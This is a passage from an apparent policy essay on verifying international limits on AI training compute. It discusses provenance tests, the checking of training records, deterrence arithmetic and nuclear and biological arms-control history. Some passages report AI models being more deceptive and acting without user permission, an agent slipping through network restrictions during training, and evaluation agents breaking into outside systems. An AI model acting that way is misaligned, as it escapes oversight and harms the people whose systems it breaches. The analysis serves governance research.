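For an agreement between rivals, the developer's motives matter more than the model's. A company selling a model wants high scores, and any resulting error makes its training look larger than it was. A state hiding a violation wants low scores, so that its training looks smaller. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 is 0.39 units above Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model released a few months earlier. If a model as capable as GPT-5 performed only as well as Claude Opus 4, the formula would estimate about a tenth as much compute. A violator would therefore need only a modest drop in performance to hide most of its training compute.

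A verifier with access to the model itself could train it further on the subject of the test, which has brought back hidden abilities in some experiments. With access only to the model's answers, the verifier would have to treat every score as a lower bound on the model's ability, because a low score can't rule out a hidden ability.

### Limiting abilities instead of compute

One reply is that states want to prevent dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon, and limit FLOP only as a stand-in. An agreement could instead prohibit models that pass certain tests. The verifier would then not have to estimate training compute from a model's abilities. Developers could no longer use better methods, distillation or reinforcement learning to get around the limit, because the rule would apply however they trained the model. The limit also wouldn't need lowering every year, as a limit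 on compute does when methods improve.

The problem doesn't go away, though, since the rule would now depend entirely on the tests.

The two sides would have to agree on which abilities to test and how. They would need more than one score, because models have different strengths. Ho and colleagues find that Anthropic's models do better on a coding test than their general capability predicts and worse on a test that uses images, while roughly the reverse is true of Google's. A limit on general capability could therefore miss a model that is unusually strong in one dangerous field. Tests for particular dangers avoid this problem, but they can't cover a danger that nobody has thought of. They also go out of date, as most standard AI tests do within months or years.

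A model's abilities can still improve after training ends. More computing at the time of use, better software around the model or a little extra training could push it over a limit it was under when tested. The verifier would have to leave a safety margin, and nobody knows how large it should be.

Test results can also be used without converting them to compute, by comparing scores over time. An unexpected jump could prompt an inspection. Ho and colleagues tried this on simulated data and could usually detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months. But when the pace hadn't changed, their method raised an alarm in 38 percent of trials on average. They recommend treating an alarm only as a reason to investigate further.

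Compute limits still have one advantage that is hard to replace. A developer can calculate a planned run's compute before it starts, so both sides know in advance whether the agreement allows it. A model's abilities are much harder to predict, so under a limit on abilities, a developer acting in good faith might discover only after training that it had broken the rule. Testing at intervals during training would give earlier warning, but only at sites where the developer lets the verifier in. A model trained at an undeclared site can't be tested until an outsider gets access to it, which may never happen if the state keeps it for its own use.

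## Tracing how a finished model was made

A verifier can learn little from a model's test scores about how its developer made it, but the model may hold other traces of its provenance, meaning the data, earlier models and computing that went into it. How much a verifier can recover depends on its access. A verifier with the least access can only send prompts and read the answers. One with more access can examine the model's weights, or parameters, and one with the most also has the developer's records of the training run.

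### Tests that need only a model's answers

Developers often make a new model by fine-tuning an older one, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. This usually changes the model only slightly, so the old and new versions give similar answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) uses this similarity to test whether one model derives from another. The verifier sends the same prompts to the suspect model, its possible parent and several unrelated models, then measures how closely the other models' answers match the suspect's. If the possible parent matches significantly better than every unrelated model, the suspect probably derives from it.

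However, similar answers can have other causes. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) shows that models trained separately on similar data can resemble each other more than a model resembles its own descendants. *TokenPrint* (2026), a test that compares the tokens to which each model assigns the highest probability, also makes many mistakes. Given one related pair of models and one unrelated pair, it rates the related pair as more similar about 86 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

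Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid the problem by using the order of the parent's training data. Models retain recent training texts better than earlier ones, and a fine-tuned model inherits this pattern. The parent's developer takes a random sample of its training texts, measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each one, and calculates the correlation between that probability and the text's position in training. Developers normally shuffle their data, so an unrelated model should show no correlation, and the developer can calculate the exact probability of a given result occurring by chance.

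The researchers tested over 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the probability of getting such a strong correlation by chance was around one in 100 million or less. A verifier could therefore set the false-alarm rate at one in a million and still recognize most of these models. In some cases, a few hundred tokens of a model's text are enough to trace it, but the parent's developer must first repeat the last part of its training several times with the data in a different order. A version of the test that requires less computation needs several hundred thousand tokens.

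This could help a company show that someone has built on its model. It is much less useful when the parent model is itself the secret, because the state that trained the parent would have to provide the training order. According to *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026), tests based on models' answers can show that two models are related but usually not which came first, and the closest existing method that does show which came first needs the models' weights.

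### Tests on the weights

Weights provide stronger evidence because training starts from random numbers. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of units, and the starting numbers affect which unit takes which role. Two models trained from different starting numbers therefore have their units in unrelated orders, while fine-tuning a model mostly leaves its units in place.

The test in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. Units in related models tend to match those in the same position, while the matching in unrelated models is random, so the false-alarm rate is again known exactly. Among 21 models with the same design as Meta's Llama 2, the test identified all 69 related pairs out of 210. One of the related models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than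 a third of Llama 2's original amount, so even extensive fine-tuning did not erase the evidence.

Some changes to the weights can defeat this test without affecting how the model behaves. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a second test that survives such changes, and even the retraining of whole layers. It also works on models of different designs, and it identified which layers of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters Meta had reused in two smaller ones. Unlike the first test, it does not have an exact false-alarm rate. The results for 141 unrelated pairs were as expected, but that is too few pairs to confirm a rate of one in a thousand.

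Later work supports the same conclusion. The test in *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) perfectly separated related models from unrelated ones in its benchmarks, including fine-tuned, compressed and cut-down models. It also correctly classified ten public Llama 2 models, three related and seven unrelated. These results are good, but the samples were small and mostly consisted of models whose owners had no reason to hide anything.

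Such tests are very useful even without a treaty. *modelDNA* (2026) reports that over 60 percent of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, list no parent model. Its tool compares a sample of a model's weights with a database of known models and can decline to give a verdict when the evidence is weak. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the tool needs 100 to 300 megabytes of weights instead of the full 15 gigabytes.

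For an agreement on training compute, these tests fill one of the gaps left by capability scores. If they show that a new model descends from a known open model, the verifier can add the parent's training compute to the total. But finding no match doesn't show that the developer trained the model from scratch, because the parent may be missing from the database. The verifier also needs the weights, which a state is unlikely to hand to a rival. The two sides would probably have to run the test on a computer they both trust and release only the result.

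### What remains of a copied model

Weight tests also fail to detect distillation, which already distorts estimates of training compute. A student model can start from its own random weights, so it inherits none of its teacher's. Zhu and colleagues count such a pair as independent by definition, and Thakur and Khoury present the ability to tell distilled models from true descendants as a strength of their method. That ability helps in a dispute over stolen weights, but a verifier checking whether a state has used another country's model as a shortcut would get the result "unrelated".

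That leaves similarities in the answers, which are weaker evidence because training on similar data can also produce them. A model may also have picked up another model's phrases from web pages that quote them. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled its models, but did not publish that evidence at the time, so outsiders could not judge it.

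The teacher's owner may have better evidence in its own records, such as logs of accounts that requested huge numbers of answers in a pattern that suits training. These could show that someone collected the answers, though not that a particular model learned from them. They also belong to one of the parties to the dispute, and the owner has no such records if the teacher is an open model that the state runs on its own computers.

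### Whether a text was in the training data

A verifier may also want to know whether a developer trained on particular texts, such as a forbidden collection on weapons. Models usually find texts from their training data more predictable than similar texts they have never seen. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, measure the difference like this:

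memorization of a text = average loss on texts held out of training − loss on that text

A high result suggests that the text was in the training data. The signal is noisy for a single text because some texts are easier to predict than others, but it becomes much clearer over many texts. The method is therefore better suited to testing a whole collection than a single document.

The comparison also needs suitable held-out texts. Kuditipudi and colleagues point out that an earlier test of this kind works only if those texts stay private, because a developer who had them could also train on them.

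The signal also weakens over time. In experiments on small models, Choi and colleagues found that memorization of a text peaked just after a model trained on it and then faded. A finished model may therefore show little trace of texts from early in its training, so the test works better on copies of the model saved during training. Even a clear result shows only that the developer used the text, not how much computing the whole run took.

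### Checking a training record by re-running parts of it

With the developer's records, a verifier can check the history itself. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed an early and detailed scheme for doing this under an international agreement:

1. At random times, software built into each AI chip saves a hash of the model weights in its memory. A hash is a short code that would almost certainly be different if the weights were.
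2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data in order, the settings and a series of checkpoints (saved copies of the model). It gives the verifier a hash of the transcript, which commits it to that version without revealing the contents.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a register of chip owners, read the saved hashes and check the chips for tampering.
4. For each hash, the developer has to produce a transcript that accounts for it.
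5. On computers that both sides trust, the verifier picks some pairs of neighboring checkpoints, repeats the training between them and compares the resulting weights with the reported ones.
6. If they match closely enough, the verifier uses the transcript to check the rules, such as a limit on total compute.

Shavit estimated how many chips inspectors would have to check in a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. To have a 90 percent chance of catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP within a month of its completion, they would have to check about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. But a run a tenth of the size uses a tenth of the chips, so inspectors would have to check ten times as many chips to catch it. Enforcing the draft superintelligence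 treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore take about 2,300 inspectors.

The weak point is that a developer might be able to invent a transcript that passes. The comparison in step 5 comes from an earlier method called proof of learning, and researchers had already found forged records that passed its checks. Choi and colleagues addressed all the practical attacks published by then, partly by making the developer commit in advance to the starting numbers and the order of the data. They also used memorization to check every segment with little compute, so only suspicious segments had to be re-run. The checks can use as little as 1.3 percent of the original training compute.

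The researchers do not claim that their method is secure against every forgery, and they think it would almost certainly miss a change to only a few texts. Missing such small changes matters less for a compute limit, because a developer who exceeds the limit by much has to leave out a substantial part of the run. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed detecting code and data designed to fool such checks as an open problem.

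### Why an honest re-run may not match

A verifier can't demand an exact match in step 5. Computers round the result of almost every calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and different chips add in different orders. *Hawkeye* (2026) warns that these differences can build up over a training run and change the final weights and even the model's behavior.

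A verifier can check training more reliably by re-running short segments than by repeating the whole run. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that two complete runs from different starting numbers produce different but equally valid models, whereas a few steps from a known checkpoint should match apart from rounding. The verifier still has to choose a tolerance for these differences that is small enough to leave little room for forgery but large enough to avoid accusing honest developers.

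A developer can remove the rounding differences by fixing the order of every calculation. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) did this in *OPEN-1B*, a model with 1.6 billion parameters. Anyone can repeat any step of its main training run on an ordinary computer, even one with a different make of chip, and get exactly the same numbers. But training took about five times as long as with normal, optimized software, and the run used about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP by the usual approximation, around 1/250 of the draft treaty's limit.

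Few states would accept a fivefold cost for all their AI training. The alternative, approximate matching, becomes harder if a country makes its own chips, because the trusted computers would need the same chips or the matching would have to allow larger differences. Scher and Thiergart already call computing facilities that both sides trust "a tall order", and a rival's unfamiliar chips would make those facilities harder to trust.

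### Signed records and mathematical proofs

An approach that takes less computation is to record every training step and repeat only a few. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system in which a program running beside the training software takes a fingerprint of the weights and data at each step and adds it to a signed chain, so that later changes to the record can be detected. The program then repeats a random 1 percent of the steps. On a model with 2 billion parameters, the system slowed training by at most 19 percent.

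At that rate, the system would usually miss a single false step but would have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of 300. In tests on a smaller model, it detected almost every change to the data large enough to corrupt a model in known attacks. The earlier memorization method did poorly when the developer had secretly added data, because signs that the model learned the declared texts don't rule out training on others.

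The main weakness is that the program that signs the record runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma assume the developer can't forge or alter it. This may be reasonable for a research competition, one of the uses they have in mind, but it is a lot to assume about a government with its own hackers and chip engineers.

Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid that assumption. They let a developer prove mathematically that it carried out a computation correctly, without revealing the model or the data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that cover every training step from proofs of a single property. A compute limit requires a proof of every step, which is slow. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per step for a model with 10 million parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters is 10,000 times larger.

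Proofs of a single property are much faster to produce. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) generates one in 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, regardless of how long the training took. The developer commits to the finished model, the auditor chooses test texts, and the proof shows that the model performs on them as the developer claimed. This prevents the developer from substituting another model during an evaluation, but it does not show how much compute the training used.

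### Training that nobody disclosed

Even a perfect record covers only the runs that the developer discloses, so a state could prove every step of a permitted run while training a forbidden model elsewhere. Shavit acknowledges that companies could publish authentic transcripts without proving that they had trained no other models. His scheme addresses this through the chip register and random inspections. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a known cluster, but excludes undeclared computing from its scope.

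The verifier would still need a chip count to rule out other runs. If the count missed 10,000 H100s, a developer could use them to complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month, and nothing in the records would look wrong.

The methods differ in how much else they would lose if chips became harder to track. The last column of the table covers only what each method shows about a disclosed model or run.

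| Method | What the developer must provide | Trusted hardware or software | Chip count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers | Access to the model; for the strongest test, the parent's training order | None | Not needed |
| Comparing weights | The weights | A trusted computer, if the weights are secret | Not needed |
| Shavit's scheme | Transcripts and access to chips | Logging software in each chip and trusted computers | Needed |
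| Re-running segments alone | Transcripts and checkpoints | Trusted computers, if the records are secret | Not needed |
| *Training Witnesses* | A signed record | A signing program that the developer can't forge | Not needed |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | A commitment to the model or run, and the proof | None | Not needed |

An independent chip factory would do the most damage to Shavit's scheme, since its chips might be missing from the register and lack the logging software. It would not affect the comparison of two finished models, which does not depend on the chips that trained them.

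That comparison could occasionally expose an undisclosed run. A weight test can detect that two models fine-tuned separately from the same parent are related, even without access to the parent. If a state submitted two such models with records showing that each was trained from scratch, at least one record would be false, and the verifier would have reason to look for a third model. But the verifier would have nothing to compare if the state withheld its secret model and every model derived from it.

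## Whether an agreement can rest on evidence found after training

If chip records became unreliable, an agreement might have to depend much more than current proposals do on tests of finished models, which can only happen after training is over. Wasil and colleagues want reliable warnings that come before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage. Construction work may reveal a violation that early, but tests of a finished model usually can't. The objection to late evidence is that nobody can reverse a training run. Defenders of late evidence can reply that most laws work by punishing people afterward, and that the prospect of punishment prevents many violations.

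### What discovery cannot undo

A model's weights are a file that anyone with access can copy. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Inspectors can delete every copy they find, but they can't know whether the state has kept another. A state that claims to have deleted a model has to prove that no copy exists anywhere. More generally, Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state can easily prove it has an ability by demonstrating it, but may need a great deal of evidence to prove that it lacks one.

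Using a model also takes much less equipment than training it. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Running it takes about 8 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so 1,000 H100s could produce about 50,000 tokens a second even at 4 percent of peak speed, a tenth of what the earlier examples assumed for training. That is enough for a thousand copies of the model to each write 50 tokens a second at the same time. The building that houses the chips may look like a supermarket from above.

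*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that a halt has to come before anyone trains a dangerous model. Once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments have to control the use of AI as well as its training, which requires more invasive checks. A model that can do AI research might also find training methods efficient enough to make up for limits on hardware, so one successful violation could make the next harder to detect.

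Discovering a violation after training can still limit the damage, because the violator's chips limit how many copies of the model it can run. With 1,000 hidden chips, it can run about a thousand copies of such a model. Other countries could therefore reduce the gain by finding the chips or cutting off the supply of new ones. But this remedy relies on tracking chips, which we are assuming the verifier can no longer do.

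### Models that outsiders cannot test

Several AI companies kept strong models from the public in 2026. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but scrapped the release after internal tests. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company planned to keep refining the underlying model, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17. In the seven weeks between the cancellation and the successor's release, the public could not test the finished model, and most of what people knew about it came from OpenAI.

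A developer could also restrict a model's release. On November 5, OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI reported critical flaws to the software's maintainers so they could fix them. A government that wanted to use such flaws against a rival would have strong reason to keep both the flaws and the model secret.

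The gap between released and unreleased models may be large. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen anonymous sources who say that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Some people at the companies want to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others question whether to train new ones at all. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) points out that neither company has adopted such a policy for its next generation of models.

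None of these companies was hiding a treaty violation, and outsiders learned of the models quickly. OpenAI explained its decision to a newspaper, and employees talked to reporters. An Anthropic mathematician also revealed the strength of an unreleased version of Claude by using it to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. A verifier could watch for achievements like that, but a government could keep its results secret too, and it would have no customers or investors to impress. The 2026 cases show that a developer can use a model internally without letting outsiders test it, but not how long a government could hide the model's existence.

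### How large a penalty would have to be

Even a violation that nobody can reverse may not be worth committing. Suppose a state expects to gain *G* from a prohibited model, other states have a chance *p* of detecting the violation, and they impose a penalty *L* if they do. If detection comes in time to cancel the gain, the state gets *G* only when it escapes detection. The threat deters it if

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*G*

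If detection comes too late, the state keeps the gain either way, and the condition becomes

*pL* > *G*

With *p* = 0.6 and *G* = 100, the penalty has to exceed about 67 in the first case and 167 in the second. The table gives the same calculation for other chances of detection.

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if detection cancels the gain | Penalty needed if the violator keeps the gain |
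|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11 | 111 |
| 60% | 67 | 167 |
| 30% | 233 | 333 |
| 10% | 900 | 1,000 |

The difference between the columns is always 100, the size of the gain. Timing therefore matters most when detection is likely. At a 90 percent chance of detection, late detection requires a penalty ten times as large as early detection. At 10 percent, the difference is small relative to the penalty, because the violator will probably escape in both cases.

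In practice a violator might keep only part of the gain. Security flaws lose their value once someone fixes them, and a model loses some of its value when better ones appear. If the violator keeps a quarter of the gain after detection, the penalty at *p* = 0.6 has to exceed 92, which is the 67 from the first case plus the 25 the violator keeps.

Detecting a violation also doesn't guarantee a penalty. If other governments acted on only half of the violations they detected, the penalty in the late case would have to exceed 333 instead of 167. They would also have to know whom to punish. Harack and colleagues contrast wars between states, in which the attacker is obvious, with cyberattacks, which are common partly because victims often can't tell who is responsible. Other governments can locate a data center, but they may not be able to tell which government trained a model that turns up on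 the internet.

False accusations weaken deterrence as well. If a state that complies still has a chance *f* of being punished, complying is less attractive, and the condition for late detection becomes

(*p* − *f*)*L* > *G*

With *f* = 0.1, the penalty has to exceed 200. If innocent and guilty states were equally likely to suffer the penalty, no penalty would deter anyone. Capability tests could come close to that for models near a compute limit, because they often can't show which side of the limit a model falls on.

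Under the draft superintelligence treaty, countries would start with diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions, and could then escalate to other ways of disrupting the project. Penalties could also target individuals. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* mentions Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal of a 20-year prison term for anyone caught developing superintelligence. That might deter a company's staff, but a government is unlikely to prosecute people for working on a project it ordered.

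Raising the chance of detection may be easier. Increasing *p* from 0.6 to 0.8 reduces the necessary penalty in the late case from 167 to 125. Wasil and colleagues suggest paying whistleblowers, as the United States does for reports of securities fraud. Informants there can receive 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines, and three shared $83 million after exposing the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch. Informants are especially valuable when the model is inaccessible, though people in a secret government project would need a safe way to make contact.

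### Decisive advantages and irreversible accidents

All of these conditions assume that other states can still impose the penalty after they discover the model. If the model gives its owner a decisive military advantage, they may not be able to. The gain then rises while the largest possible penalty falls. Suppose that the largest penalty is 500. At *p* = 0.6 the expected penalty is 300, so other states can't deter a violator that keeps the benefits and expects to gain more than 300.

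Even a small chance of a decisive advantage can cause this problem. A 2 percent chance of an advantage worth 10,000 adds 200 to the expected gain. For a state that would otherwise gain 100, this triples the penalty needed to deter it, from 167 to 500.

Discovery after training could still give other states time to respond, because a state that has finished a model might need months or years to build new weapons or put a new military plan into effect. Nobody knows how long this period would be. For cyberattacks it could be very short, since OpenAI's *Path to Astra* states that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Harack and colleagues also warn that military AI may not lead to the kind of mutual deterrence that nuclear weapons did.

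The response to a late discovery might be dangerous too. The draft treaty acknowledges that leaders may have to weigh the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves. Resuming their own development would remove the violator's lead, but also the protection that the agreement was meant to give everyone.

Accidents raise a different problem, because punishment doesn't compensate anyone for an irreversible disaster. A state might be deterred by the danger to itself. If it believes there is a chance *a* of an accident that would cost it *D*, then, for late detection, deterrence requires

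*pL* + *aD* > *G*

A state that believed it had a 10 percent chance of losing 1,000 would expect to lose 100 from accidents alone, enough to offset the gain in the example. But the states most likely to violate an agreement are those that think, perhaps wrongly, that the risk is small.

An accident can also happen before there is a finished model to test. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's agents got through a gap in the company's network restrictions during a training run, and OpenAI stopped the run. Two months earlier, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Neither accident was irreversible, but an agreement meant to prevent an irreversible one can't rely on testing models after release.

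### Nuclear tests

Nuclear test monitoring is the most successful example of verification that detects acts after they happen. The network built for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force, records vibrations in the ground and sound waves in the sea and air. It also samples the air for radioactive material. More than 20 of its seismic stations recorded North Korea's first nuclear test on October 9, 2006, and a station in Canada detected radioactive gas from the test about two weeks later.

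The UN Security Council imposed sanctions within five days of North Korea's first nuclear test. North Korea, which had never signed the test ban, carried out five more tests by September 2017 and still has its weapons. The first explosion had a yield of under one kiloton, while most estimates for the sixth are above 100 kilotons. Detection was fast and nearly certain, but the sanctions failed because they were too small to outweigh what North Korea believed it gained.

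India's nuclear tests offer a comparison between early and late detection. In 1995, American satellites spotted preparations for a test, and India held off under pressure from the United States. In May 1998, American intelligence missed the preparations and India carried out its tests. The United States imposed sanctions but lifted most of them by late 2001, and India remained a nuclear power. Many other things had changed by 1998, including India's government, but American pressure worked only when it came before a test.

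Even a nuclear explosion may leave ambiguous evidence. In September 1979, an American satellite recorded a double flash, the typical sign of a nuclear explosion, over the ocean far south of Africa. A White House panel concluded that the flash was probably not from a nuclear explosion, but many intelligence analysts disagreed, and nobody was punished.

A training run is much harder to detect from a distance than a nuclear test because it doesn't shake the ground or release radioactive gas. States also usually need several tests to develop advanced weapons, so a penalty after the first can still slow the program. A single training run, however, may produce a model that is ready to use. Developers do need smaller experiments and earlier models first, but a permitted project could provide many of those.

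### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development and possession of biological weapons but has no verification system. The Soviet Union helped to write it, then secretly expanded its biological weapons program until it employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax from a military facility in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. When the United States raised suspicions the following year, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the program only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in October 1989, more than 14 years after the treaty took effect.

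The consequences were mild. Britain and the United States pressed Soviet leaders in private, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the program in 1992. Russia agreed to let the two countries visit suspected sites, but the visits ended in the mid-1990s without access to the main military laboratories. The convention allows members to complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States and China also have vetoes, so an AI agreement that relied on the Council for penalties would have the same weakness.

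In one respect, biological weapons resemble AI models more closely than nuclear weapons do. A small hidden sample of bacteria can grow into a new stockpile, much as one copy of a model's weights can become thousands. The program's long survival also suggests that a state can keep a very large secret project going for years, even when many people could reveal it.

The comparison fails because a secret violation of an AI agreement could matter more to other states. Harack and colleagues explain that the Biological Weapons Convention lacks verification partly because the great powers, which had nuclear weapons, thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten their security. Another reason was that inspectors would have had to collect information about civilian biotechnology, including trade secrets. By contrast, states did not conclude the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had worked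 out how to verify it, which took decades. If governments come to see advanced AI as a decisive technology with no substitute, they are unlikely to accept a treaty under which a violation could go undetected for 14 years.

### Iraq and South Africa

Inspectors found Iraq's secret uranium enrichment program late, but before it had produced a weapon. The program dated from the early 1980s, and some of the work had taken place at the Tuwaitha research center, where the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material. After Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered the program within months. Iraq had not yet enriched enough uranium for a bomb, so the inspectors could still undo its progress. They destroyed or removed the equipment, and the last of the weapons-usable uranium left the country in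 February 1994.

Even with those powers, the inspectors missed Iraq's 1990 plan to make a bomb quickly from the fuel of its safeguarded reactors. Iraq disclosed the plan only after a senior official defected in 1995. The discoveries also led the agency to adopt a new model agreement in 1997, which gives inspectors more information and wider access, including to places where a state has declared no nuclear material.

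Iraq was later wrongly suspected of reviving its nuclear program. Harack and colleagues note that Saddam Hussein continued to obstruct UN inspectors because he feared they would reveal information that foreign powers could use to attack his regime. His obstruction looked like evidence of hidden weapons. In March 2003, the International Atomic Energy Agency reported no evidence of a revived program, but the United States and its allies invaded that month. Their own search found no revived program either. A state with secret military data centers could refuse inspections for similar reasons, even if it had trained no illegal models.

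South Africa is an example of what inspectors can establish when the government wants them to succeed. It built six nuclear weapons in secret, dismantled them, and then joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the weapons only in March 1993. South Africa was not punished after the disclosure, and building the weapons had not violated the treaty because the country had not yet joined. Over about two years, the International Atomic Energy Agency used the enrichment plant's operating records to reconstruct how much enriched uranium the plant had produced, and compared the result with the material that remained. It found no reason to think South Africa had withheld any.

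Re-running parts of a training record is a similar kind of reconstruction, but it doesn't let inspectors account for the product in the same way. The uranium a plant has produced must be somewhere, such as in storage, a weapon or waste, and moving some of it leaves less behind. Copying a model's weights leaves the original unchanged, so an accurate history of how a state trained a model wouldn't show how many copies it had made. Inspectors in Iraq could also destroy equipment that had taken years to build, whereas destroying a data center wouldn't destroy a model stored elsewhere.

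### Checking a model before its owner can use it

Evidence that arrives after training may still come before the developer can use the model. Harack and colleagues separate four moments that an agreement can schedule independently: when the developer applies the rules, when it commits to a record of what it did, when the verifier checks that record, and when enforcement follows. A verifier generally wants short delays between these moments so that a violation can't continue for long, though a developer may prefer longer ones because keeping sensitive records sealed protects its secrets. Both may accept a faster schedule if it makes cooperation more stable, since a quick and accurate response reduces the gain from cheating.

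How quickly verifiers must detect a violation depends on breakout time, the time a state would need to achieve what the agreement forbids. Harack and colleagues borrow the idea from nuclear verification, where it affects how often inspectors must visit. Monthly checks might catch a cluster of 10,000 H100s at about the time it reached 10²⁵ FLOP, but a cluster of 100,000 would need only about three days and could finish a run between checks. The draft superintelligence treaty accepts this risk by letting countries keep their chips. Its drafters estimate that if countries dismantled the chips and the supply chain instead, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them, giving others much longer to intervene.

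Harack and colleagues also describe a way to hold back a finished model. Hardware at the data center would encrypt the model before it left, and the developer could not copy or use it until the verifier had completed its checks and released the key. The verifier would never get the readable model. If the checks revealed an inconsistency, the verifier could delay the key, and the developer, having already paid for the training, would be under pressure to resolve the problem. In the earlier example, cheating detected after training would then bring the developer no gain, and the penalty needed to deter cheating would fall from 167 to 67.

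The method needs hardware that the developer can't bypass. The AI chips or separate equipment could do the encryption, but Harack and colleagues say it is unclear how separate equipment would recognize which data to encrypt. Encrypting everything that leaves the site would avoid that problem but might be much less efficient. Separate equipment could in principle cover chips from a factory outside the agreement if those chips were in a declared data center, but it would not cover a model trained at an undeclared site.

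## What the signals establish together, with and without chip records

An undeclared data center is still the hardest case for a verifier without chip records. Satellite images, electricity records and equipment orders can each make a site look suspicious, but none shows that anyone there is training AI. Together, though, several weak signs at the same building might justify an inspection.

### How weak signs add up

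The value of a sign depends on how much more often it appears at violating sites than at innocent ones. If the verifier expresses its suspicion as odds, it can combine signs by multiplying:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the sign at a violating site ÷ chance of the sign at an innocent site)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a country has one violating building for every 1,000 innocent ones of similar size, so the odds that a given building is violating start at 1 to 1,000. A satellite image then shows cooling equipment that is 20 times as likely to be found at a violating site as at an innocent one, which raises the odds to 1 to 50. Electricity records show a high, flat load that is 10 times as likely at a violating site, which raises the odds to 1 to 5. That is a probability of about 17 percent, which is far from proof but high enough that few governments would ignore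 it.

However, the second factor must compare only buildings that already show the first sign. Suppose 90 percent of violating sites have a flat load, compared with 9 percent of all innocent buildings, which gives the factor of 10. Among innocent buildings with heavy cooling, perhaps 45 percent have a flat load, because many are cryptocurrency mines or cold-storage warehouses. A flat load then only doubles the odds, to 1 to 25.

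Suppose the verifier also has a record of a large, undeclared shipment of AI chips to the building, and that such a record is 50 times more likely at a violating site than at a compliant one. The odds become 10 to 1 in favor of a violation if the image and the load are independent, and 2 to 1 if a Bitcoin mine could explain both. Bitcoin mines use chips built only for mining, so a record of AI chips rules out a mine as the explanation, which the image and the load do not.

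| Evidence about the building | Odds if the signs are independent | Inspections per violation found | Odds if a mine could explain both signs | Inspections per violation found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1,000 | 1,001 | 1 to 1,000 | 1,001 |
| Image | 1 to 50 | 51 | 1 to 50 | 51 |
| Image and load | 1 to 5 | 6 | 1 to 25 | 26 |
| Image, load and chip shipment | 10 to 1 | 1.1 | 2 to 1 | 1.5 |

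More weak signs could in principle replace the shipment record. It would take about six, each worth a factor of 2 and each still informative after all the others. It is hard to think of six. Koopmanschap and Barten discuss vibrations from compressors and fans, noise and electromagnetic emissions, but a mine also has fans, and the sensors have to be close to a site that the verifier already suspects. They also consider the network traffic of a training run, but the distinctive part stays inside the data center, and the traffic that leaves is modest and irregular.

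These factors also depend on the violator behaving like an ordinary data center owner. If the violator makes the building look and draw power like a factory, each sign is about as likely there as at an innocent site, so its factor is close to 1. Multiplying many such factors still gives about 1.

### What facility evidence takes from chip records

The table treats the chip shipment as separate evidence that a verifier could lose while keeping the rest, but some of the most useful facility estimates already include chip data.

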